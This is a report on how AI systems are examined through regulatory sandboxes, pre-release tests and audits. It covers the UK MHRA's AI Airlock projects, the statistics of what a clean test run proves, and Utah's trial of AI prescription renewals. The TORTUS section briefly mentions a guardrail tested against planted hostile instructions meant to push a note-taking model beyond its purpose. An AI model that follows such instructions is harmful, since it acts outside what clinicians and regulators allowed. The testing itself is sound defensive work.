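# Testing AI in regulatory sandboxes and auditing models before and after release: how it works and what it can reveal

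## What sandboxes, pre-release tests and audits are meant to show

Governments, companies and outside assessors have three main ways of examining an AI system. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a rule waived. A pre-release test is an examination of a model before the public or customers can use it. A post-release audit is an examination of a system already in use, against a stated standard or claim, by someone other than the team that built it. (In computing, "sandbox" also means an isolated test environment, a system closed off from the outside world in which engineers can run a program safely. No regulator need come into it.)

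Nine cases from 2023 to 2026 show how much these methods reveal in practice. The first three are the British medicines regulator's sandbox for medical AI, Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, and the sandboxes of the European Union's AI Act. The next three are the US government's testing of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), a group of trials with human participants, and an update to GPT-4o that passed OpenAI's tests and that the company then withdrew. The last three are New York City's audit law for hiring software, the assessor METR's work inside AI companies, and the research and disputes over auditors' access.

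### From development to use

Testing begins while a model is still in development. The company's own staff do most of it, and government institutes and specialist organisations also do some for the most capable models. Testers give the model questions or tasks and record its output, often before the product around it is finished. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the purpose is to assess the risks of deployment and so inform the decision to release. The company can then release the model, hold it back or repair something first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, reports that British and American government testers found safety issues which developers then addressed before release.

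In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out an existing product with a limited group of real customers, under conditions the regulator sets. The firm and the regulator can both see things that no laboratory test would show, such as what customers ask for and where they get stuck. At the end, the regulator has to decide whether to allow the product on the market and on what terms, or whether the rule needs changing.

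The regulatory sandbox comes from British financial regulation. On the recommendation of the Government Office for Science, the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to study how firms might try out new products "without incurring all the normal regulatory consequences", as Jones (2015) reported in *FCA reveals plans for 'regulatory sandbox'*. The FCA published its plan, *Regulatory sandbox*, in November 2015. From June 2016, firms could apply to test products in a live market, with safeguards for customers, in one of two six-month periods a year, according to the FCA's later *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

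Audits come after release. An outside firm, a research group or a public body usually carries them out, using the company's records and evidence of how the system behaves in use. In response to the findings, a regulator may act, a customer may stop buying, or an insurer may change its price. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding that was accurate when the auditor reached it can mislead within days or weeks, because the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or because users start to behave differently. The resulting change in performance is usually called drift.

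Release is a less clear dividing line than this sequence suggests, because companies can use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. Some outside evaluators therefore want to test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told the news outlet Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

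### Tests, evaluations and audits

People use terms such as "test" and "evaluation" loosely, but the differences matter to anyone relying on a result. A test is a single procedure with a recorded outcome. For a chatbot that answers the public's questions about symptoms, a test might consist of giving it 1,000 written cases of medical emergencies and counting how often it fails to send the patient to hospital. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for anything that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. An evaluation of the chatbot could therefore include many tests, a trial with patients and a study of how the company running it handles complaints.

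An auditor starts from a claim or a standard and asks whether the evidence supports it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats test results as one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, data, documentation and development records. Suppose the company claims that its chatbot recognises 99 per cent of emergencies. A good score on the 1,000 cases helps, but the claim could still fail an audit if the company had kept no record of which version was tested, or had chosen the cases after seeing the answers. A mediocre product can pass an audit if the company made only modest claims about it, so readers of an audit report need to look at the claim before the verdict.

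### What to measure in a medical chatbot

The 1,000 written cases test what the model can do alone. Real patients do not present their symptoms as written cases, so a second kind of test measures what people achieve with the chatbot by scoring the patient's decision instead of the model's reply. A third would measure how people change with prolonged use. Someone who has consulted the chatbot every week for a year may have stopped ringing the doctor or learned to describe symptoms better. Weidinger and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2023. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises their framework as having layers for capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The last layer includes effects on institutions and society that emerge only at scale. The effects of prolonged use on individuals fall somewhere between the second and third layers.

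A language model can do much better on medical scenarios alone than people do when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on ten scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. All three models have long been overtaken, so these figures do not show the error rates of current chatbots. The result still matters for how models are tested, because a company that had only the higher figure could not have worked out the lower one.

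Prolonged use is harder to study. It may lead to over-reliance, where people check a system's output less than its error rate warrants, and it may weaken or strengthen their skills. These are second-order effects, meaning changes in what people do, believe or can do that result from using a system, whether or not its output was correct. To detect them, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly, preferably including after taking the system away.

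Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had software that detects polyps, while they used it, and after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the last phase did not differ significantly from the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The software therefore helped these doctors while they used it, but the study detected no lasting effect. A moderate loss of skill remains possible because the interval is wide, and three of the seven performed 25 or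 fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, did find a decline in detection. Nineteen experienced endoscopists detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection software and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain some of the fall. The studies differ in what they counted and in whether the software was still in routine use when doctors worked without it, so deskilling remains possible but unproven.

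*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also surveyed the same users of social chatbots twice. Among the 439 who completed the second survey, sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Surveys of this kind cannot establish the cause, because people whose social lives are shrinking for other reasons may be more likely to keep talking to a chatbot.

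The practical obstacle is time. The less experienced Norwegian doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies on average almost two years after their first in the trial. A test lasting days or weeks before release cannot detect a change that slow, and a six-month sandbox like the FCA's would have ended long before then. After release, a company can study its usage logs (records of real conversations or actions) if it keeps them and chooses to examine them.

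### What the examiner can see

An outside examiner can see those logs only if the company hands them over. Writers on auditing classify access by how much of the system the examiner can see. With black-box access, the examiner sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs. White-box access adds the internal workings, chiefly the weights (the numerical values set during training) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe access as a series of levels, starting with the output alone, then the scores or probabilities behind it, then the model's hidden layers one by one, from the output inward.

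The middle level of access is called grey-box access, but the term has no agreed definition. Brundage and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as the model's written reasoning or a sample of internal logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the records of a deployed system, which include usage logs, the standing instructions that the model receives and traces of its actions, but no internals. An auditor who is offered grey-box access would therefore benefit from asking the company exactly what it includes.

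Much of what an auditor of the medical chatbot needs lies outside the model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements* uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documentation, data and the company's internal evaluation results. Black-box access would be enough to measure how often the chatbot misses a heart attack in a set of written cases, but not to find out whether the company had seen the same failure in its own tests six months earlier. Some tests also need a different version of the model. A model's refusals can hide whether it is able to help someone make a poison, so Brundage and colleagues list access to versions with minimal safeguards. Such versions make it easier to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation.

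Staff inside the company usually have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that controlled testing misses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete visibility. One response is to give evaluators deeper access when the stakes are higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but a significant jump in capability may call for grey-box access and substantially more information.

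### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers have all the access they want and test the chatbot on 1,000 cases, and it handles every one safely. What has the company learned about the chatbot's failure rate?

Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A large *p* would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run counts against a large *p*. The convention is to rule out every value that would have produced a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is the value that solves

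(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So the 95 per cent upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed, and caution against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) had given surgeons much the same warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and recommended the short form for series of more than 30 operations.

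For *n* = 1,000 the bound is 0.3 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate into expected failures by multiplying it by the number of uses. Even a rate as low as 0.3 per cent means 30,000 expected failures in ten million uses.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in ten million uses |
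|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero, but the clean result can't rule out thirty thousand, and running enough tests to do so soon becomes impractical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates a continuous measure of risk for each query, rather than counting failures, and extrapolates its growth from a small sample to the scale of deployment. This takes far fewer tests, but it relies on the extrapolation being accurate.

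Testers can easily claim too much even from the modest bound of 3/*n*. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases concern children, the bound for children is 3/50, or about 6 per cent. Repeating the same questions also helps less than it seems to. The stress-testing study drew 9,000 answers from each model, but used only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 answers had been clean, 3/*n* would have given a bound of about 0.03 per cent. But if failure depended entirely on the prompt, the testers would have had only 90 independent cases and a bound of about 3 per cent. The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" reported in a drug trial to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a grader catches only half of the chatbot's dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

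AI agents complicate the arithmetic further because they carry out tasks in many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers start the agent at each milestone ten times, and it never succeeds. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment with the evidence still supporting, at 97.5 per cent confidence, a risk of at most 1 in 100 that it completes the task. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the paper's analytic bound covers 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty results cover only 10.

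All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. The *p* in the formula is the failure rate on cases drawn the way the testers drew them. If doctors wrote the 1,000 cases in full sentences with every symptom included, but frightened people at night leave out half their symptoms, the chatbot may fail far more often than 0.3 per cent of the time without contradicting the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the transport assumption, meaning that success rates measured from prepared starting points are an upper limit on the rates in deployment, and they state that the audit does not test it. Running more cases of the same kind would not test it either, because that requires watching real patients use the chatbot.

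## The UK medicines regulator's sandbox for medical AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, and software counts as a device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In 2024 the agency opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox for such software, with the National Health Service (NHS) and the Department of Health and Social Care. The device regulations date from 2002 and largely assume that a product behaves the same way every time and does not change after it goes on sale. Products built on language models often vary in their behaviour and change after release. The agency wanted to work through real products with their makers to find out where its rules and guidance fitted badly.

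### Stages and settings

Each project has four stages, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). In the orientation stage, agency staff and the firm establish what the product does and which rules apply to it. In the planning stage, they look for gaps in those rules and write a test plan with hypotheses, methods and a timetable. In the test stage, the firm runs its experiments while agency staff examine the most relevant regulations and standards in detail. The review stage turns the results into recommendations.

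The tests take place in up to three settings. A simulation is a workshop in which regulators, clinicians, engineers and lawyers talk through scenarios without needing to run any software. In virtual testing, the firm runs the model on real or synthetic data in a digital test environment, which the pilot's participants had to supply themselves. In the hospital setting, the product runs alongside doctors on anonymised patient data, but nobody uses its output to make decisions about patients. This protects patients from an unproven product, but it prevents the test from showing whether they would do better or worse with it. Doctors may also check the output more or less carefully than they would if it affected patients' care.

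A firm that completes the Airlock receives no approval for its product, which must still meet the ordinary requirements for medical devices.

About 40 developers applied for the pilot during two weeks in autumn 2024, and more than three-quarters were firms with 50 employees or fewer. The agency shortlisted nine and accepted five. One became insolvent and withdrew, and the other four completed the pilot in March 2025. Applicants for virtual or hospital testing needed their own data and test environment, and the agency favoured applicants that were ready to start. The four are therefore probably better prepared than the average developer of medical AI.

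### Philips: one model judging another

Philips brought AutoImpression to the sandbox. This feature, in early development, drafts the "impression", the short summary in a radiology report. Testing it requires many reports, including some of uncommon abnormalities, so Philips had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports based on real ones in MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records. A language model then wrote impressions, and another scored each from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (how well the report's findings support the impression).

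Two radiologists each checked the judge's scores for 70 impressions, giving 140 verdicts on each criterion. They agreed with the judge in 84 per cent of verdicts on clarity, 78 per cent on groundedness, 75 per cent on accuracy and 65 per cent on completeness. Some of the disagreement was systematic, as the judge tended to give high marks, often a 9. It also gave higher marks to impressions that contained recommendations, even ones the radiologists thought inappropriate, such as advice to operate.

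The MHRA calls the underlying problem circularity. If the model that writes the text and the model that judges it have the same fault, the judge will pass the faulty text, however many synthetic reports are added. The agency also says that MIMIC-IV was part of the training data of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the language model used in the pilot, so the test material was not new to the model.

Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know the right answer without asking any model. Philips did this with 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, altering each in five ways, such as swapping left and right or negating a finding. The pilot report does not give the share of planted errors that the judge caught. It concludes only that the judge needs refinement to better identify clinically significant errors.

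The human ratings used as a benchmark were not very reliable either. Two radiologists in the same pilot compared 20 synthetic reports with their originals, and their grades showed no significant correlation except for a single negative one. The agency suggests that the sample was too small or that the raters had too little training in the scoring scale. Nobody assessed AutoImpression's clinical accuracy, for lack of time. The project therefore tested a testing method, and its results give hospitals no reason to trust or distrust the product.

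### AutoMedica: no hallucinations in 436 answers

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from published guidance, mainly from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the British National Formulary, a standard reference on medicines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. This is meant to prevent hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported by the source. AutoMedica tested two versions of SmartGuideline. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which, and human evaluators checked the answers.

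| Version | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, so by the 3/*n* rule the 95 per cent upper bound on its hallucination rate is about 0.7 per cent. The baseline's rate was 5.3 per cent, so SmartGuideline does hallucinate less on questions of this kind.

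The questions, however, came from NICE guidance and the British National Formulary, the sources SmartGuideline searches, so every question had an answer, or something close to one, in the database. A doctor on a ward may ask about a patient with three conditions whose guidelines conflict, or about something no guideline covers, and the 0.7 per cent bound does not apply to those questions. Even within the test, phrasing affected whether the system answered. It answered a question about signs that a patient with venous leg ulcers needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria" for the same disease.

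ChatGPT-4o, the baseline, gave 23 hallucinated answers. Of these, 12 contained information that the MHRA describes as correct but unsupported by the underlying source, eight cited the wrong guideline, and only seven contained factual errors, with some overlap between these categories. Counting only answers with factual errors, SmartGuideline had none and ChatGPT-4o had seven, a much smaller gap than the headline result. A general chatbot is also a weak baseline for a system built around the guidelines. Comparing SmartGuideline with the same model supplied with the relevant passages would have shown how much AutoMedica's own retrieval method added. A comparison with a doctor looking up the guideline by hand would have shown whether the product improves on current practice, but the pilot had no time for that.

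The strict safety rules behind the early version's clean record also made it reject questions in slightly unfamiliar wording, and it left about one in twelve unanswered. AutoMedica reduced these failures by adding data on medicines and improving the system. The company rated the remaining ones as carrying no clinical risk, since a missing answer gives a doctor nothing to act on. This is reasonable if the doctor then checks the guideline, but less so if the doctor is in a hurry and relies on memory.

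### OncoFlow: explanations that clinicians want

OncoFlow's product prepares cases for the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. One part extracts facts such as tumour size from medical reports, and another matches the patient to treatment guidelines. The company expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain but language models to perform better. Using 12,000 anonymised reports on breast cancer patients from Barts Health, an NHS trust in London, it found that the rule-based software performed too poorly to be a serious alternative. The best language-model configuration extracted the relevant facts with up to 90 per cent accuracy. The hallucination rate in testing was 3.4 per cent.

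The company then tried several ways of explaining the output. It used two statistical techniques, SHAP and LIME, to estimate how much each input contributed to a result. These indicated, for example, that the spread of cancer to distant organs strongly influenced the output. OncoFlow also had the model write out its reasoning and quote the guideline passages it had used.

In a survey of 16 clinicians, 75 per cent called it "extremely important" to understand the AI's reasoning. Only 19 per cent were satisfied with a brief summary, while the rest wanted step-by-step reasoning or a full breakdown of inputs and logic. The survey measured preferences, and clinicians can like an explanation that doesn't help them catch mistakes. To test whether the explanations help, OncoFlow would have to give clinicians some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and compare how many they reject.

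### Newton's Tree: monitoring software and the people who use it

Newton's Tree makes a monitoring service called FAMOS for AI products that hospitals already use. Its dashboard tracks the quality of the incoming data, the AI's outputs over time and how often staff agree with the AI. A shift in the data or the outputs can be an early sign of drift, for instance after a hospital changes its scanners. Very high or rising agreement can be a sign that staff rely too much on the AI.

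The company tried FAMOS with chest X-ray software from two manufacturers at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, with four human readers at each site. The published results are interim and cover 180 reports, while the planned sample was close to 3,000 patients. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and worked irregular hours, including nights. In Leeds, three of the four were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and all sessions took place between nine and five.

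According to the summary of the MHRA's pilot report, the project "identified a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital. The report's case study is more cautious, saying that the trend may suggest a susceptibility to over-reliance and that a single reader could be responsible for it. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because readers who learn when the software is right will also agree with it more often. Proving over-reliance would require counting how often readers followed the software when it was wrong. The design also cannot separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness, because the Glasgow and Leeds readers differed in both.

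Still, a laboratory test of the X-ray software would not have included a night shift, and nobody would have known to look for the pattern. But the project found no established method for deciding how large a change should trigger an alarm, and participants in the accompanying workshop were unsure whether the manufacturer or the hospital should respond to an alarm.

### Phase 2: controlled tests against real use

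The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). Three went through virtual and "real-world" testing, and the other four took part only in workshops. The term "real-world" here covered testing with retrospective or synthetic data.

TORTUS, one of the three, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. Its maker, TORTUS AI, has registered it as a device in the lowest risk class, on the basis that it only documents what happens. If the model adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the product begins to function as a higher-class device. The company therefore tested two safeguards. A system called the Shell finds and removes hallucinated content, and a "context guardrail" blocks typed instructions that would push the model beyond note-taking.

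The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) reports that in virtual tests, the Shell cut the share of text segments that went beyond the product's purpose from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent, a reduction of about 86 per cent. In real use, the share fell from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent, or by about 55 per cent. The agency's programme report describes the Shell as consistently effective in both environments, but on these figures it was much less effective in real use. Precision, a score that falls when a note contains invented material, was 0.998 in virtual tests and 0.989 in real use. Both scores are high, but the shortfall from a perfect score was about five times as large in real use.

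The context guardrail did well in virtual tests, where the testers had planted many hostile instructions. In real use, doctors were not trying to trick their note-taking software, and the guardrail made no significant difference. It may still be worth having against the rare person who does try, but the virtual tests overstated how much it would help in everyday use.

The results also look different when counted by whole note instead of by text segment. The MHRA reports that about 39 per cent of real notes contained something beyond the product's purpose without the safeguards, and 20 per cent with them. These figures are compatible with the segment-level ones. If a note has *k* segments and each goes out of scope independently with probability *q*, the share of notes affected is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *k* = 17, a *q* of 2.9 per cent gives 39 per cent of notes and a *q* of 1.3 per cent gives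 20 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 1.3 per cent, but a doctor signing off notes would care more about the 20 per cent.

A product can also go beyond its intended purpose without hallucinating. Numan, a digital health company, brought an AI system for people trying to lose weight to the sandbox. Workshop participants regarded general diet advice as harmless, but no longer thought so once the product explained a particular patient's blood results and retained earlier ones. Each feature carried little risk alone, so reviewing each new feature separately would have missed the change in purpose.

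### Human checking and meaningful thresholds

Many of these products depend on a person reading the output before anyone acts on it. The agency concluded from phase 2 that this checking may weaken as users become familiar with a product that is usually right. The conclusion is plausible, and the Glasgow trend is consistent with it, but the phase 2 evidence for it was mainly the judgement of workshop participants. They suggested monitoring how long users spend on a review and how much they edit. Both measures are ambiguous, since a doctor may also edit less because the drafts have improved.

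Phase 2 also highlighted the difference between a change that statistics can detect and one that matters to patients. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 10 per cent of cases. With 100,000 cases before an update and 100,000 after it, a rise to 10.5 per cent would be clearly detectable but might matter little in practice. With 20 cases in each period, a doubling of the miss rate would mean about four misses instead of two, which could easily be chance.

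Eye2Gene helps to identify inherited retinal diseases. Few patients have these diseases, and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis, so the correct diagnosis may be unknown. Octopath, which examines tissue samples for cancer, detected about 91 per cent of the cases it should have, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. DeepX AI, a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, could perform well overall but poorly on darker skin, for which British data are scarce. The MHRA therefore recommends that manufacturers justify their alarm thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and monitor subgroups where this is clinically relevant.

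### Planning for change: Safe Summarisation

Regulators have two tools for managing a device that changes after release. Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's continuing duty to monitor a device in use, through incident reports, performance data and user feedback. A predetermined change control plan, agreed before release, sets out which changes the manufacturer may make later without a new assessment, the limits on those changes and the checks they require.

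NHS England worked out how the two could fit together for Safe Summarisation, a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records for clinicians. Its plan covers changes to the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each type of change has its own triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off.

Suppose that monitoring shows summaries leaving out relevant details, and the developers want to reword the prompt. They first check that the plan allows the change and identify which aspects of performance it could affect. They then test the new version on hallucinations, groundedness and completeness, which the monitoring also tracks. Under the plan, the new version goes into use only if it meets every threshold, and monitoring then continues. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*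 adds that a plan should state when the hospital must return to an earlier version. Going back to working without AI may be harder, because staffing and routines will have adapted to the tool.

Replacing the underlying model is a bigger change than rewording a prompt, and workshop participants thought most replacements would need a fresh assessment. But the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its risk. DeepX AI gave the example of removing a clinician's confirmation step, which can greatly increase risk without changing the model. Small changes can also add up, so participants wanted plans to track their combined effect and set a point at which the product needs reassessment.

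The scheme depends on accurate measurements, and an automated judge may share the blind spots of the model that writes the summaries, as in the Philips project. The MHRA concluded that such a judge is not sufficient on its own. The plans also had no formal basis in British law while phase 2 was running. Draft regulations published in 2026 would provide one, but only for devices that must be assessed by an approved body (an organisation authorised to certify devices). They would not cover a self-certified product in the lowest class, such as TORTUS.

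### Limits, evaluations and the next sandboxes

The MHRA acknowledges that it verified little. In the pilot's virtual testing, its staff did not review the firms' technical files, some of which did not yet exist, and had no access to the test datasets. AutoMedica's 0 out of 436, for example, is therefore the company's own result. The agency considered this limited checking appropriate for a programme meant to find problems in regulation. In phase 2 the firms again carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and the analysis, while the agency advised on hypotheses and methods. The pilot's workshops had no structured method of analysis, and the agency treats their findings as exploratory.

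Outside evaluators studied how each phase of the programme worked, but not whether the products worked. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team under Carl Macrae held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Participants found the process open and collaborative, and firms said it brought forward safety work they would have had to do eventually. They also said the short timetable limited the depth of testing. The evaluators noted a tension between guiding a firm and remaining independent of it.

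The research agency Woodnewton evaluated phase 2 and also found high satisfaction. Some participants thought the workshops were too theoretical, or dominated by the people who knew the regulations best. Technical experts wanted 6 to 12 months for testing, but phase 2 allowed about five. The most consistent complaint was that the programme had not yet turned its findings into clear guidance. The pilot alone had produced 40 recommendations, and the phase 2 report recommends that the regulator develop guidance on several of the same subjects, including human oversight and post-market surveillance.

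The Department of Health and Social Care is funding a third phase with £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). Applications opened in October 2026. The phase focuses on post-market surveillance and the safe management of devices throughout their life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

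On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE opened a separate sandbox for mental health AI, with funding from the Wellcome foundation. It will bring together developers, clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness to work out what evidence these products need and what safeguards are proportionate. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37 per cent of adults have used a chatbot for help with their wellbeing or mental health. Device regulation may apply only to chatbots with a medical purpose, even if people use others for the same help.

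## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Unlike the MHRA's sandbox, which waived no rules, Utah's gives a company a temporary exemption from a state rule. In return, the company accepts safeguards and gives the state data on what happens. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the scheme. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for granting exemptions is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign each exemption.

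In January 2026 Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah under such an agreement. State law otherwise reserves renewals for licensed professionals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

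### What Utah allowed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the text the parties signed in October 2025, despite its title. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take enforcement action over these renewals as long as the company follows the agreement. All other laws still apply, and the office can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

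The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The original list included several blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The office later removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital, which left 190.

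To get a renewal, a patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. The chatbot asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, what side effects they have had, what else they take and whether their health has changed. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal.

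Before the process starts, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this notice to continue, and can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a doctor. The AI must refer a case if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information, such as a newer prescription in Surescripts with a different dose. The doctors who take these cases work for Doctronic's own telehealth service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

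In return for the exemption, the company reports to the office every month. It must say how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients it learns of. It also supplies a random sample of redacted conversations.

### Who is liable

The agreement preserves a harmed patient's right to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or be able to cover the cost.

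The individual doctor's position is less clear. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and the office says this puts an accountable practitioner behind each order. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The patient can still go to court, but the threat of losing a licence, which gives ordinary prescribers a strong reason to be careful, is much weaker here.

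### From full review to sampling

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In phase one, a doctor checks every AI renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor checks every one afterwards. In phase three, doctors check only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and the cases that the AI passed to doctors are analysed each quarter.

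The signed text set phase one at the first 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000. The office has since changed the first of these limits. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described the threshold in January as 250 per medication class, which was not what the agreement said.)

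The change means phase one can show much more. Under the original rule, it would have covered 250 patients across 192 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before all the drugs reach phase two.

If all 250 renewals in a group are safe, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.2 per cent, or 12 in every 1,000, on the rate of unsafe renewals in that group. That rate might be tolerable for vitamin D but hardly for blood thinners. The bound is weaker for any one drug, because the drugs in a group may not be renewed equally often. The blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, are in the same group as aspirin, which could account for most of the 250 renewals.

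Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence, because renewals for the same person are not independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a user forgot to mention kidney disease, all of that person's renewals could be wrong.

A more basic problem is that the agreement sets no pass mark. It specifies what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not how much agreement would justify less review. The office therefore has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

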